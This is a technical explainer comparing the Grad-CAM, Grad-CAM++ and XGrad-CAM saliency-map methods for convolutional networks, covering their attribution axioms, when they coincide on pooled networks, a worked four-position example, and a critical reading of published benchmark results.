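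Compared with Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM reduces the sensitivity error by a factor of 3.7 and the conservation error by a factor of 5.9. This is good evidence that its channel totals are more accurate, but weaker evidence that its heatmaps are. If Grad-CAM made every channel's total 30% too small and got everything else right, both of its errors would be about 0.3, close to the measured values. The published averages can't rule out this case, in which Grad-CAM's finished heatmap would still be the same as Ablation-CAM's because rescaling removes a common factor.

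### How much of the Grad-CAM++ error is scale?

Setting all the weights to zero gives an error of exactly 1 on both measures, so a method with errors far above 1 does worse than a blank map. Any error above 1 is due to the scale of the weights, since multiplying the Grad-CAM++ weights by a small enough constant would bring both errors down to about 1 or lower without changing the heatmap.

The excess arises because, with alphas close to 1/2, the Grad-CAM++ weights are about $Z/2$ times as large as those of Grad-CAM+, or 98 times as large on VGG-16's 14×14 grid. Even if the Grad-CAM+ map added up exactly to the class score, Grad-CAM++ would have a conservation error of about 97.

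Conservation alone, like the equation assumed for Grad-CAM++, has essentially no effect on the finished heatmap. Only sensitivity constrains the heatmap, because it fixes the relative weights of the channels.

If some channels have negative drops, Grad-CAM++ would fail sensitivity at any scale, because it never gives a channel a negative weight. At the best scale, its error would be at least the negative drops' share of the total, and at most 1. Fu and colleagues don't report the error at that scale. They suggest that breaking the axioms may explain why Grad-CAM++ distinguishes classes poorly, but the errors they measured can't support this because they come mostly from scale. Its lack of negative weights is a better explanation.

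Jung and Oh compared each method's weights with the channels' Shapley values, which they estimated from 10,000 random orderings. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which ignores scale. On 500 ImageNet images with VGG-16, Ablation-CAM scored 0.972, Grad-CAM 0.489, XGrad-CAM 0.406 and Grad-CAM++ 0.385. Their own method, LIFT-CAM, which estimates the Shapley values in one backward pass, scored 0.980.

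The comparison that gives XGrad-CAM a low score seems to mix two quantities, so the score may not contradict Fu and colleagues' result. A Shapley value is a channel's total contribution, while XGrad-CAM's weight is a contribution per unit of activation. For example, if a linear network has two channels with correct weights of 1 each and summed activations of 10 and 1, their Shapley values are 10 and 1. The cosine similarity between these values and the correct weights is only 0.77. Ablation-CAM (in Jung and Oh's version) and LIFT-CAM use totals as weights, so they score higher. A fairer test would multiply each XGrad-CAM weight by its channel's summed activation before comparing it with the Shapley value.

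### What the axioms leave open

Sensitivity and conservation concern only channel totals, not where in the image the contribution goes. HiResCAM, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, has the same channel totals as XGrad-CAM, so it does equally well on both axioms, but the two maps can look quite different. In the toy channel with a gradient of 0.9 at the top left and zero elsewhere, the whole contribution of 3.6 comes from the top-left cell. HiResCAM puts all of it in that cell, while XGrad-CAM spreads it over the four active cells as 1.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, so more than half goes to cells that have no effect on the score.

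This breaks what *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) calls the dummy axiom, which requires zero attribution for anything the output doesn't depend on. The paper shows that Grad-CAM can violate it when gradients vary across positions, and the toy channel shows that XGrad-CAM can too.

Cai describes a similar trade-off between HiResCAM, which gives each position its Shapley value to first order, and Grad-CAM, which keeps the shape of the feature maps but may lose the Shapley values. XGrad-CAM fits neither category because it keeps both the shape of each feature map and the first-order total for each channel.

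Both axioms also apply only to the raw map. In the toy layer with weights of 1 and −1, the final ReLU clips negative values, which raises the map's total from 0 to 8, and rescaling changes the total again. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) evaluates CAM's finished map and finds that it violates completeness, implementation invariance and sensitivity as Sundararajan and colleagues define it, partly because of the clipping and rescaling. XGrad-CAM also ends with these two steps.

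Fu and colleagues concede that gradient-based CAM methods generally violate two other axioms, continuity and implementation invariance. Continuity requires nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs to have nearly identical explanations. XGrad-CAM violates it in the bicycle example. If both summed activations fall from 1.51 to 1.49, the score barely changes, from 0.02 to 0, but the gradients drop from 1 to 0, and XGrad-CAM's channel totals drop from 1.51 to 0.

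Implementation invariance requires the same explanation for any two networks that give the same output for every input. CAM methods violate it because their maps depend on the chosen layer, and two networks can compute the same function through different feature maps. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025) wrongly lists implementation invariance among the axioms that XGrad-CAM is built on.

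Later work supports using gradient times activation but also shows its limits. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a smooth enough model, any attribution satisfying completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals gradient times input plus a remainder, which is zero for a linear model. This makes $G_k$ a natural choice near the end of a network, where the score is almost linear in the feature maps. For cases where the score is not close to linear, *Integrated Grad-CAM* (2021) proposes averaging the gradients over a series of images from a baseline to the input image, so that the attribution still reflects an earlier rise in the score if the score has levelled off by the end.

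A method may fail an axiom for reasons that a better formula could not fix. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM++ does not generally satisfy its four reliability axioms, but also that one of them is not well defined for heatmaps. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, for piecewise linear networks, no map with one value per input can both account completely for the output and stay the same wherever the network's local linear function stays the same. A linear function of $n$ inputs has $n$ weights and a bias, but the map has only $n$ values. Their own method, FullGrad, therefore makes separate maps for the biases and adds them to the map for the input.

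## When do the three schemes give the same map, and when do they differ?

At the last convolutional layer of a pooled network such as ResNet-50, CAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM produce exactly the same heatmap, while Grad-CAM++ generally produces a different one. On VGG-16, and at earlier layers of almost any network, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM can all differ. In those cases, the difference between XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM depends on whether the gradient tends to be higher or lower where the channel is active.

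### XGrad-CAM on a pooled network

In a pooled network, every gradient in channel $k$ equals $v^c_k / Z$, which is why Grad-CAM's average gives back CAM's weight. Putting the same gradients into XGrad-CAM's formula gives

$$w_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}} = \frac{v^c_k}{Z} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}} = \frac{v^c_k}{Z}$$

The sums cancel unless they are zero. After a ReLU, they are zero only when every activation in the channel is zero, and then the channel's weight has no effect on the map.

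The result follows because XGrad-CAM's weight is a weighted average of the gradients, and any weighted average of equal numbers is that number. Weighting each position by the square of its activation, or by its distance from the centre of the picture, would also give CAM. Fu and colleagues correctly describe XGrad-CAM as a generalisation of CAM, but that is no reason to prefer their formula to others that also reduce to CAM.

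Fu and colleagues prove the same for their version of Ablation-CAM. Removing a channel from a pooled network lowers the score by $v^c_k$ times the channel's mean activation. Dividing this drop by the channel's summed activation gives $v^c_k / Z$.

Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM agree whatever layers follow the pooling, because the gradient is the same at every position within a channel. This holds for the softmax probability and any other score computed from the pooled features. *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (2024) works through a case in which the network returns an embedding, a list of numbers for comparing pictures, instead of class scores, and the gradient there doesn't depend on position either.

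The choice of layer matters more than the choice of score. The proof applies only to feature maps that feed directly into the pooling. One layer further back, the gradients pass through a convolution and usually a ReLU, which is active at some positions but not others, so the gradients within a channel are no longer equal at every position.

### Comparing the methods on ResNets

The last layer of a ResNet therefore can't be used to compare Grad-CAM with XGrad-CAM. Fu and colleagues ran their comparison on VGG-16. Draelos and Carin had the same problem with HiResCAM, which also reduces to CAM on networks with global average pooling. They built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in one dense layer without that pooling, so that the methods could give different maps. Cai's benchmark has a separate row for XGrad-CAM on VGG-16 but not on the ResNets, where it would have repeated Grad-CAM's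 results.

Some published comparisons report a difference between XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM on a ResNet. In *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026), XGrad-CAM has an average drop of 22.53% on ImageNet with ResNet-50, against 26.32% for Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC 2007 the figures are 4.47% and 10.97%. The two formulas are the same at the layer just before the pooling, so if both maps had come from that layer, each pair of figures would be identical apart from rounding. The gap must come from something else, such as an earlier layer or a difference in the code, and is not evidence that XGrad-CAM's formula is better at the last layer.

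### Grad-CAM++ on a pooled network

Let $\bar A^k$ be the mean activation of channel $k$. The gradient at any position times the summed activation is $v^c_k \bar A^k$, which is exactly the channel's contribution to the class score. Every position in the channel therefore has the same alpha, $1/(2 + v^c_k \bar A^k)$. Adding up $Z$ equal terms gives the channel weight:

$$w_k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{v^c_k}{2 + v^c_k \bar A^k} & \text{if } v^c_k > 0 \\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } v^c_k \le 0 \end{cases}$$

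Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced the alphas to treat positions within a channel differently. Here all the gradients in a channel are equal, so the alphas reduce to one factor per channel, which is smallest for the channels that contribute most to the score. If two channels have the same mean activation, but one contributes 10 points to the score and the other 1, CAM weights them in a ratio of 10 to 1 and Grad-CAM++ in a ratio of 10/12 to 1/3, or 2.5 to 1.

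The Grad-CAM++ weight also changes from picture to picture, whereas CAM gives a channel the same weight for "dog" in every photograph because it uses the classifier's weight. With $v^c_k = 1$, the Grad-CAM++ weight is 1/3 when the channel's mean activation is 1 and 1/6 when it is 4, so a feature four times as strong adds only twice as much to the map before rescaling.

This factor can overcorrect for object size. In the example with objects covering 15, 4 and 2 of 80 positions, a pooled network has a gradient of 1 at all 80 positions, so CAM, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM show the three objects as equally bright. Grad-CAM++ gives weights in the proportions 1/17, 1/6 and 1/4, which makes the smallest object more than four times as bright as the largest.

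In a real pooled network, most channels contribute so little that the factor is close to 1/2, and Grad-CAM++ differs from CAM mainly by ignoring negative classifier weights.

Grad-CAM++'s weights are proportional to CAM's only if no active channel has a negative classifier weight and all the active channels with positive weights contribute equally to the score. If the contributions are unequal but small, the weights are approximately proportional. Both conditions depend on the classifier and the picture as a whole, not on the shape or position of anything in it.

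The loss of negative weights should be most visible for a class to which the network assigns a low probability. Cai's example uses ResNet-18 and a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The class to explain is "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid and the network's least likely class. Cai argues that a good map for the orchid should not focus on the animals, and lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods whose maps are wrong in this example. A possible explanation, based on the formula, is that much of the evidence for such a class should be negative, but Grad-CAM++ builds its map only from the remaining positive weights.

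Chattopadhyay and colleagues also report results for ResNet-50. The position weighting has no effect at that network's last layer, so any advantage of Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM there would have to come from dropping negative weights or shrinking the strongest channels.

### The covariance identity

On other networks, the gradients vary within a channel, and the gap between XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM has an exact expression. Cai writes the XGrad-CAM weight as the mean of the product of gradient and activation, divided by the mean activation. A bar denotes a mean over the $Z$ positions of one channel.

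The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. It is positive if the two tend to be high in the same places, and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low. The mean of gradient times activation is therefore

$$\overline{g^k A^k} = \bar g^k \bar A^k + \mathrm{cov}(g^k, A^k)$$

Dividing by the mean activation gives XGrad-CAM's weight on the left and Grad-CAM's, which is $\bar g^k$, as the first term on the right:

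$$\frac{\overline{g^k A^k}}{\bar A^k} = \bar g^k + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(g^k, A^k)}{\bar A^k}$$

This holds for any network and any layer, as long as the channel's mean activation isn't zero. The two weights are equal when the covariance between gradient and activation across the grid is zero. This happens in a pooled network, where the gradient is the same at every position, and also when the feature map is constant.

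To see when the last term is large, replace the covariance with the correlation $\rho$ times the two standard deviations:

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(g^k, A^k)}{\bar A^k} = \rho \, \sigma_g \, \frac{\sigma_A}{\bar A^k}$$

The final fraction measures how unevenly the activation is spread. If a channel is equally active at half the positions and zero elsewhere, the fraction is 1. If it is active at only one of VGG-16's 196 positions, the fraction is about 14. The weights can therefore differ most for channels that respond to a small detail, provided that the gradient there differs from the gradient elsewhere.

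The on-off case gives a formula that is easier to picture. Suppose the channel has the same activation over a fraction $f$ of the grid and zero elsewhere. Let $g_{\text{on}}$ be the mean gradient over the active positions and $g_{\text{off}}$ the mean gradient over the rest. XGrad-CAM's weight is $g_{\text{on}}$. Grad-CAM's is $f g_{\text{on}} + (1-f) g_{\text{off}}$, so the difference is

$$(1 - f)(g_{\text{on}} - g_{\text{off}})$$

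For a small object, $f$ is close to zero, so Grad-CAM's weight is mostly $g_{\text{off}}$, the gradient where the channel has detected nothing.

### When the sign flips

The two weights have opposite signs when the covariance term outweighs the average gradient and points the other way. For an on-off channel with a positive gradient where it is active, Grad-CAM's weight is negative if

$$g_{\text{off}} < -\frac{f}{1-f}\, g_{\text{on}}$$

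If a VGG-16 channel is active at 10 of its 196 positions and its gradient averages 1 there, an average gradient below about −0.054 at the other 186 positions makes its Grad-CAM weight negative. Grad-CAM then subtracts the channel from the map even though its activation raises the class score. Grad-CAM can also add a channel whose activation lowers the score.

A weighting error does more damage when it flips a channel's sign than when it only makes the channel too weak. A weak channel still highlights the right place, but a channel with the wrong sign erases the object it responds to or lights up an object that should be dark.

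### VGG-16's max pooling

One source of the covariance is the max pooling after VGG-16's last convolutional layer. In the backward pass, it sends each 2×2 block's gradient only to the position with the largest value, so at least 147 of the 196 gradients in every channel are zero, and any nonzero gradient is at the most active position in its block.

Suppose the gradient is the same positive number $\gamma$ at all 49 selected positions. Grad-CAM then gives every channel the weight $\gamma/4$. XGrad-CAM gives each channel a weight of $\gamma$ times the share of its total activation that lies at the selected positions. If the activation is smooth, the four values in each block are nearly equal and this share is close to 1/4. If each block has at most one active position, the share is 1. XGrad-CAM can therefore give a channel with isolated peaks up to four times the weight of one with broad,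 even patches.

The dense layers above also make the two methods differ, since they have separate weights for each of the 49 pooled positions. But the max pooling would make the methods differ even if those weights were all equal.

### How large the gap is in VGG-16

The errors that Fu and colleagues measured for the two axioms also limit the sum of the covariance terms. Grad-CAM's map differed from the class score by 30.3% on average and XGrad-CAM's by 5.1%, so the totals of the two maps must differ by between 25.2% and 35.4% of the score on average. By the identity, this difference equals $Z$ times the sum of the covariances over all channels.

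Covariances of opposite sign can cancel in that sum, so the differences in single channels could be larger than the figure. The sensitivity errors avoid this cancellation because Fu and colleagues added them up channel by channel. The errors were 0.313 and 0.085, so the absolute differences between the two methods' channel totals sum to between 23% and 40% of the summed absolute drops.

The covariance terms in VGG-16 are therefore too large to ignore. But the averages don't show how often a weight changes sign. They also don't show how much the finished heatmaps differ, because rescaling would remove any factor shared by all the weights.

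### What Grad-CAM++ responds to instead

When the alphas in Grad-CAM++ are close to 1/2, as Lerma and Lucas found in VGG-16, a channel's weight is nearly proportional to its Grad-CAM+ weight, which is never below its Grad-CAM weight. Apart from the scale factor, Grad-CAM++ therefore raises a channel's weight or leaves it nearly unchanged, whereas XGrad-CAM can raise or lower it.

The Grad-CAM++ formula also uses a channel's activations only through their sum, so moving them to different positions while keeping the gradients in place doesn't change the channel's weight. The Grad-CAM weight doesn't change either, because its formula contains no activations. Of the three, only the XGrad-CAM weight depends on whether the channel is active where the gradient is positive.

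At the last layer of a pooled network, Grad-CAM++ gives zero weight to a channel that counts against the class. In other networks it can give such a channel a positive weight, because positive gradients raise the weight even at positions where the channel is inactive.

### An example with four positions

A small constructed layer with three channels, P, Q and R, and four positions in a row shows these effects together. Positions 1 and 2 hold two objects of the class, and positions 3 and 4 hold an object of another class. A single dense layer without a bias follows, so the gradients are its weights.

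| Channel | Activations | Gradients | Grad-CAM weight | XGrad-CAM weight | Grad-CAM++ weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.1, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.151 |
| Q | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0.1, 0.1, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.2 | 0.077 |
| R | 0, 2, 0, 0 | −0.2, 0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.3 | 0.115 |

P responds mainly to the first object, Q to the object of the other class, and R to the second object. Multiplying each activation by its gradient and summing within each channel gives 2.1 for P, −1.2 for Q and 0.6 for R. These add up to a class score of 1.5, with P and R raising it and Q lowering it.

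XGrad-CAM gets all three signs right, while Grad-CAM gets the sign of R wrong and Grad-CAM++ gets the sign of Q wrong. The next table shows the maps. It includes HiResCAM because, in this network, its value at each position equals that position's contribution to the score.

| Method | Weighted sum | Total | After ReLU and division by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.2, −0.05, −0.15, −0.15 | −0.15 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
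| XGrad-CAM | 1.68, 1.02, −0.6, −0.6 | 1.5 | 1, 0.61, 0, 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.60, 0.38, 0.23, 0.23 | 1.45 | 1, 0.63, 0.38, 0.38 |
| HiResCAM | 2, 0.7, −0.6, −0.6 | 1.5 | 1, 0.35, 0, 0 |

Grad-CAM misses the second object. R is active only there, with a gradient of 0.3, but its other three gradients are negative and bring the average down to −0.05. R's covariance divided by its mean activation is 0.35, which is the difference between 0.3 and this average. Because Grad-CAM's weight for R is wrongly negative, R subtracts 0.1 at position 2, where P adds only 0.05, and the ReLU sets the negative total to zero.

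Grad-CAM++ shows both objects of the class, but also the object of the other class. Q is active only at positions 3 and 4, where its gradients are negative. Its weight comes entirely from positions 1 and 2, where its gradients are 0.1 and its activation is zero.

XGrad-CAM shows both objects and leaves out the third. Before the final ReLU, its map sums to 1.5, which is the total of gradient times activation. Grad-CAM's map sums to −0.15, even though the class score is clearly positive. The Grad-CAM++ total of 1.45 is close to the score only by coincidence. If all the gradients were a hundredth as large, the score would be 0.015 and the Grad-CAM++ total would be 0.024.

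XGrad-CAM isn't exact either. It makes the second object 61% as bright as the first, although the second contributes only 35% as much to the score. This happens because it uses the same weight for P at positions 1 and 2, and that weight is too large for position 2, where the gradient is only 0.1.

The alphas don't cause the Grad-CAM++ result in this example, although the products of gradient and summed activation are larger here than is typical in VGG-16. With the gradients a hundredth as large, the alphas are all close to 1/2 and the finished Grad-CAM++ map becomes 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.25, so the wrong object is fainter but still there. The other maps don't change, because their weights all shrink by the same factor.

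Grad-CAM's and Grad-CAM++'s weights depend on gradients even at positions where a channel is inactive. For example, suppose R's last gradient were 0.1 instead of −0.1. R is zero at that position, so the class score, each position's contribution and XGrad-CAM's map would all stay the same. But the second object's brightness would rise from 0 to 0.25 in Grad-CAM's map and from 0.63 to 0.78 in Grad-CAM++'s.

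These numbers illustrate a possible case but don't measure how often it occurs. The example also favours XGrad-CAM, because gradient times activation gives each channel's exact contribution with a single dense layer but only an approximation in VGG-16.

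## Which scheme does better in tests?

No scheme is best overall. Grad-CAM++ usually preserves more of a network's confidence than Grad-CAM, but it is much worse at distinguishing two classes in the same picture. XGrad-CAM separates classes about as well as Grad-CAM and scored slightly higher in a masking test on VGG-16. The evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of published tables, because the most popular measure gives large maps better scores and several recent papers report a gap between Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM on networks where the two should give the same map.

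### The original tests of Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured average drop, the mean fall in a network's confidence when it is given only the image multiplied by its heatmap. They also measured how often confidence rose, which can happen when the heatmap darkens something distracting, and each method's win rate, which is how often it caused the smaller fall. All the maps came from the last convolutional layer. In cells with two figures, the Grad-CAM++ figure comes first.

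| Network and pictures | Average drop (lower is better) | Confidence rises (higher is better) | Win rate of Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 62.75% / 82.86% | 8.24% / 3.16% | 86.56% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 36.84% / 46.56% | 17.05% / 13.42% | 70.72% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.90% / 30.36% | 22.16% / 22.11% | 60.51% |
| AlexNet, PASCAL VOC 2007 | 29.16% / 45.82% | 19.76% / 14.38% | 72.79% |
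| VGG-16, PASCAL VOC 2007 | 19.53% / 28.54% | 18.96% / 21.43% | 61.47% |
| ResNet-50, PASCAL VOC 2007 | 16.19% / 20.86% | 19.52% / 21.99% | 58.61% |

Grad-CAM++ has the lower average drop in every row, but on ImageNet its lead shrinks from 20.1 points on AlexNet to 9.7 on VGG-16 and 1.5 on ResNet-50. This fits the theory, because averaging the gradients loses information on AlexNet and VGG-16 but not on a pooled network such as ResNet-50.

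Even the VGG-16 result may not be robust. In Cai's later benchmark, the gap on VGG-16 was only 0.23 points, and Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on ResNet-50. Cai took gradients of a different score, which may explain some of the disagreement.

On PASCAL VOC, confidence rose more often with Grad-CAM's maps than with Grad-CAM++'s for both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Chattopadhyay and colleagues count the VOC results as further support for Grad-CAM++ and don't discuss how often confidence rose. A plausible explanation is that VOC pictures often contain several classes, so darkening an object of another class can raise confidence in the right one. Grad-CAM can do this because it allows negative channel weights, which Grad-CAM++ lacks. But this doesn't explain the AlexNet results, where confidence rose more often with Grad-CAM++ on both datasets.

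In the VGG-16 row for VOC, the two win rates are 61.47% and 39.44%, which add up to 100.91%. Either ties count for both methods or one of the figures is a misprint.

The gap was largest on video. On 3,000 sports clips and the C3D network, the average drop was 59.79% for Grad-CAM++ and 95.26% for Grad-CAM. A drop of 95% means the network could recognise almost nothing in the masked clips. Grad-CAM's maps may have highlighted the wrong places or may have been too dark.

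Chattopadhyay and colleagues also trained small networks both to classify pictures and to imitate a larger network's heatmaps. On CIFAR-10, the small network's test error was 6.74% with Grad-CAM++ maps, 6.86% with Grad-CAM maps and 6.78% without maps. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test pictures, so the gap between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM is 12 pictures, which is too few to mean much. On VOC 2007, imitating Grad-CAM++ maps raised mean average precision from 0.31 to 0.42, but the comparison didn't include a network trained on Grad-CAM maps.

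### Boxes and preferences

To test localisation, Chattopadhyay and colleagues fine-tuned VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2012. They rescaled each heatmap to the range 0 to 1, kept the pixels above a threshold and compared this region with the annotated boxes around objects of the class. The score is the area where the region and the boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover.

| Threshold | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
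|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the same threshold for both methods "for fairness", and they take the growing gap as a sign that Grad-CAM's maps are fainter over the object. But using the same threshold isn't necessarily fair, because after rescaling, a threshold of 0.5 keeps much less of a map with one sharp peak than of a flatter one. When each method is scored at its best of the three thresholds, Grad-CAM++ still scores higher, by 0.38 to 0.33, but the gap is half as large as at a threshold of 0.25. Testing more closely spaced thresholds might change it again.

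The preference study used 250 ImageNet pictures from five classes that VGG-16 recognised especially well. Thirteen people with no background in deep learning saw each picture with its class and its Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ heatmaps, without knowing which method had produced which map. They chose the map that best described the object or answered "same". Each picture was worth one point, divided in proportion to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23.

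This is decent evidence that people prefer the look of Grad-CAM++ maps. Chattopadhyay and colleagues go further and say that the maps inspire more trust in the network, but that doesn't show the trust is deserved. If a network recognises a bird by its head alone, a map that highlights only the head is more accurate, but people asked which map best describes the bird will probably choose the one that covers the whole bird.

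### Several objects of the same class

The main advantage claimed for Grad-CAM++ is that it shows several objects of the same class better than Grad-CAM does. Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate this with example pictures, such as groups of dogs, but never measure it. Their box test includes pictures with several objects, since the score counts all the boxes for a class, but they don't split the results by number of objects.

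The claim has spread with little support. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* repeats it without citing a test result. Dekdegue and colleagues rely on an example picture when they say that gradient-based methods struggle with multiple objects. A direct test would be fairly easy with the VOC annotations. One could group the pictures by the number of boxes for the class, then count how many of those boxes contain a highlighted region.

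The proposed mechanism is doubtful, at least on VGG-16, where the measured alphas are too close to 1/2 to correct much for object size. Grad-CAM++ could still show more objects than Grad-CAM because it drops negative gradients, as in the example with four positions. In that case, the simpler Grad-CAM+ should do about as well.

### Telling two classes apart

Chattopadhyay and colleagues largely left pictures with several classes to future work, but Fu and colleagues tested them in 2020. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on PASCAL VOC 2007 and selected 100 validation pictures that contained exactly two classes. For each method, they made one visualisation per class, and five people said which class it highlighted. The five could also answer "both" or "none", which counted as wrong.

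Fu and colleagues also ran a masking test on the ImageNet validation set. They covered the brightest 20% of each heatmap's pixels and measured how far the network's confidence in its predicted class fell, as a fraction of the original confidence. A larger fall is better because it means the covered region mattered more.

| Method | Right class identified | Confidence drop after masking |
|---|---|---|
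| Grad-CAM | 0.709 | 0.469 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.702 | 0.491 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.700 | 0.484 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.308 | 0.494 |

If each person judged both visualisations for every picture, each method received 1,000 answers. Grad-CAM's lead over XGrad-CAM is then seven answers, effectively a tie, while its lead over Grad-CAM++ is about 400. Even with only five judges, the larger gap is hard to attribute to chance. Fu and colleagues thus found the opposite of the biomedical survey's claim that Grad-CAM++ improves class discrimination.

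The likely reason is that Grad-CAM++ has no negative channel weights. Fu and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers were "both", which would have been the most direct sign of this problem.

The size of the gap may partly depend on how the researchers displayed the maps. They multiplied each heatmap by a finer map from guided backpropagation, which shows edges and textures, because the extra detail helped people recognise objects. They say this doesn't affect class discrimination, but guided backpropagation tends to show every prominent object, so even faint heat over the wrong object may reveal enough of its outline for people to name it. The plain heatmaps might have produced a smaller gap, though probably not a reversal.

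### Why the masking test misses this

Grad-CAM++ came last in the human test but first in the masking test. Fu and colleagues explain that ImageNet pictures usually contain only one class, so the masking test can't detect when a method gets worse at telling classes apart. For example, in a picture of a dog on a lawn, a map of "dog" and a map of "any animal" highlight the same place.

In the earlier example with a fur channel and a cat channel, the two methods' maps for "dog" differ only because there is a cat in the picture. Without the cat, the cat channel would be inactive and both methods would use only the fur channel. Their finished heatmaps would then be identical, so no test on that picture could distinguish the methods.

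The same problem affects the ImageNet results of Chattopadhyay and colleagues and most of the recent comparisons below. A high score on such pictures shows that a method finds the main object, but it gives little evidence of whether the map depends on the class.

The masking scores are also close together. XGrad-CAM beats Grad-CAM by 0.022, which is probably not due to chance if the scores come from all 50,000 validation pictures, but Fu and colleagues don't report the spread. XGrad-CAM trails Grad-CAM++ by a negligible 0.003.

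Masking a fixed 20% of the picture doesn't make the comparison fully fair either. Fu and colleagues blended each covered pixel with the average colour in proportion to its heatmap value, so a pixel with a value of 0.5 kept half its content. A map that is bright throughout its top fifth therefore removes more of the picture than a map with one sharp peak. This could favour Grad-CAM++, whose maps are usually broader.

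### Do larger maps win?

A heatmap that is fully bright everywhere leaves the picture unchanged, so its average drop is 0%, the best possible score, even though it explains nothing. Brighter maps in general have an advantage on this measure, whether or not they highlight the right places. Cai found that Grad-CAM++ maps lit up somewhat more of the picture than Grad-CAM maps on ResNet-50.

*DD-CAM* (2026), a paper on explanations that keep as few feature maps as possible, reports the opposite case. In one of its comparisons, XGrad-CAM had the lowest complexity, 0.1182, meaning its maps highlighted the least of the picture, but it also had a relatively high average drop. The high drop may mean that the maps were worse, or just that they hid more of the picture.

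Chattopadhyay and colleagues anticipated this objection and compared the methods at equal area. For each picture, they ranked the pixels by heatmap value, blacked out a given share starting with the lowest, and left the rest unchanged. They then plotted the model's remaining confidence against the share removed. At every step, Grad-CAM++ preserved at least as much confidence as Grad-CAM.

This is good evidence against the claim that Grad-CAM++ does better only because its maps are larger. It doesn't show how much of the 9.7-point lead on VGG-16 comes from size, because the main test used graded brightness instead of an all-or-nothing mask. The curves also have no measure of spread.

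The areas left visible may not have been equal at every step, because the published rule blacks out only pixels strictly below the cut-off. If 60% of a map is zero, the cut-off for removing the bottom half is zero, so no pixel falls below it and the whole picture stays visible. But Grad-CAM's maps probably have more zeros, so this flaw should help Grad-CAM and doesn't weaken the reply.

Insertion and deletion scores avoid most of the problem because they depend only on the order of the pixels. Insertion adds pixels to an empty or blurred picture, starting with the brightest in the heatmap, and records the area under the confidence curve, so higher is better. Deletion removes pixels in the same order, so lower is better. Two papers from 2026 report these scores and average drop for all three schemes on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Dekdegue and colleagues used up to 2,000 pictures. *One Size Doesn't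 Fit All* used 500 and gives standard errors.

| Paper | Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | XGrad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dekdegue and colleagues | Average drop (lower is better) | 26.32% | 23.60% | 22.53% |
| | Insertion (higher is better) | 61.19% | 60.08% | 64.48% |
| | Deletion (lower is better) | 18.23% | 20.94% | 18.30% |
| *One Size Doesn't Fit All* | Average drop | 54.1 ± 1.4% | 41.2 ± 1.7% | 64.9 ± 1.4% |
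| | Insertion | 50.8 ± 1.3% | 50.6 ± 1.3% | 49.8 ± 1.3% |
| | Deletion | 9.3 ± 0.5% | 12.2 ± 0.4% | 12.2 ± 0.6% |

In both papers, Grad-CAM++ beats Grad-CAM on average drop, which favors brighter maps, but is about level on insertion and worse on deletion. This is what we would expect if much of its advantage came from larger maps. The pattern doesn't hold on DenseNet-121, where *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports Grad-CAM++ well ahead on insertion too (57.8% against 51.7%) and about level on deletion.

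### A check for readers

The XGrad-CAM column in this table looks suspicious. Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should score the same on every measure at the last layer of a pooled network such as ResNet-50, but XGrad-CAM's average drop is 3.8 points better than Grad-CAM's in one paper and 10.8 points worse in the other.

The other results in the two papers conflict as well. Dekdegue and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 on VOC 2007 and four sets of plant pictures. When they subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, XGrad-CAM scored best of the three schemes on all six datasets. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, XGrad-CAM has the worst insertion score of the three in every test on a convolutional network. On pictures of flowers with ResNet-50, its average drop is 62.6%, against 33.0% for Grad-CAM. The standard errors are below 2, so sampling error can't explain the gap.

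Anyone reading such a table can apply a simple check:

- Find out whether the network averages its last feature maps over positions before classifying. The standard versions of ResNet, DenseNet, MobileNetV2, EfficientNet and ConvNeXt all do.
- If it does, compare the scores for Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM at the last layer. They should be equal apart from rounding.
- If they differ, the cause is a different layer or a difference in the code. It isn't the weighting.

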